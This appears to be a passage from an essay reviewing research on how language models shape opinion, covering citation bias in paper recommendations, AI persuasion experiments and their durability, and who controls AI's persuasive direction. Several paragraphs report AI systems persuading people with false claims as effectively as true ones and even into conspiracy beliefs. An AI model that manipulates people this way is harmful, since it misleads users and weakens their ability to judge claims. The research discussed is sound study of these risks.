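Scientists increasingly ask language models what to read, so the models' recommendations could influence which ideas survive. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that language models reproduce human citation habits when they generate references, but with a stronger bias towards papers that are already well cited. If scientists follow these suggestions, famous papers will collect still more citations, and the next model will be trained on literature that cites them even more.

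Well-cited papers may be better, so a preference for them doesn't prove that fame influences the model. *Authority Bias* describes a more direct test, which keeps a paper's content the same and changes signs of prestige such as the authors' citation records, the journal and the institution. A model that judged only content would give the same recommendation each time.

Other results are mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked several models, including Claude and ChatGPT, for the key papers in fields such as machine learning. The models recommended well-cited papers over little-cited ones, but their suggestions had fewer citations on average than the papers that were actually important. Their recommendations favoured papers that develop existing ideas over highly disruptive ones, although disruption scores have the weaknesses that Larrègue and Gingras described. They also strongly favoured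 recent work, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that preserves old views. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports that the recommendations came from fewer than five subfields.

Outsiders entered many fields after a leading scientist died. If AI models prove to have a strong bias towards famous work, they could keep sending readers to the dead scientist's papers, which might leave outsiders less room.

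### AI as a cause of conversion

Experiments on persuasion show that AI can also change people's opinions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This early result was striking because psychologists had often thought such beliefs were almost impossible to change.

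Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

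AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fits the results of repeated interviews, in which most answers returned to a baseline.

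Even so, generational replacement would take nearly eight years to move the average by 1.9 points at a realistic pace of a quarter of a point a year. If the lasting effects of separate conversations added up, one persuasive conversation a year would shift opinion faster than replacement's upper limit of about 1.7 points a year. Nobody has tested whether they add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

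AI may persuade people less outside an experiment. The participants were paid for their time, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. The debaters picked the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, so those opinions may have been easier to move than views on abortion or religion. The AI also competed against strangers, whereas the people who change our minds in ordinary life are often friends and relatives.

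The persuasiveness that lets AI change a population's views quickly could also lock those views in. In Qiu's equations, λ₂ measures how much weight users give to what the model tells them. A more persuasive model presumably raises λ₂, which could push the loop past its threshold for lock-in.

### Who would choose the direction

In these experiments the researchers told the AI which side to argue, but elsewhere whoever deploys the system would choose. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that governments, companies and political campaigns with the best systems could gain influence over those without them. Even if everyone had the same access, developers would decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activist groups compete with richer rivals.

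If opposing sides used equally good systems on the same public, their effects on average opinion might largely cancel out. A lasting shift would happen only if one side reached more people, or if many people used chatbots that leaned the same way without having been told to persuade anyone.

The experiments also give us less reason to treat conversions as evidence that a new view is well founded. In Hackenburg's studies, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to reduce its effect either. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. If AI made conversion much faster, opinion could change without waiting for a generation to die,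 but a quick change would be weaker evidence that the new view was right.

A change that AI brought about could also fail Anderson's test, which is whether the powerful had to answer the people they dominate. A government that uses AI to talk its citizens into a policy does not have to answer them, even if they can raise every objection with the AI.

### The missing generation

None of these studies follows a persistent AI system over a human generation. The chat logs cover one year, and the longest follow-up of people whom AI had persuaded is about ten months. Hao and colleagues cover 45 years of science, but AI methods changed completely in that time and no single system lasted throughout. The models WildChat's users consulted went through several versions within a year.

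A generation-long study would also lack a comparison group of people unaffected by AI, because even someone who never opens a chatbot reads articles, hears opinions and receives advice from people who do. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether a population untouched by AI still exists, and calls the long-run consequences of the loop "genuinely unknown".

Opinion surveys partly solve this problem because they include decades of answers from before chatbots existed. If interviewers also recorded how much each person uses AI, researchers could follow cohorts and see whether the spread of views shrinks faster among heavy users than among light ones. This comparison would still miss any influence that affects everyone equally.
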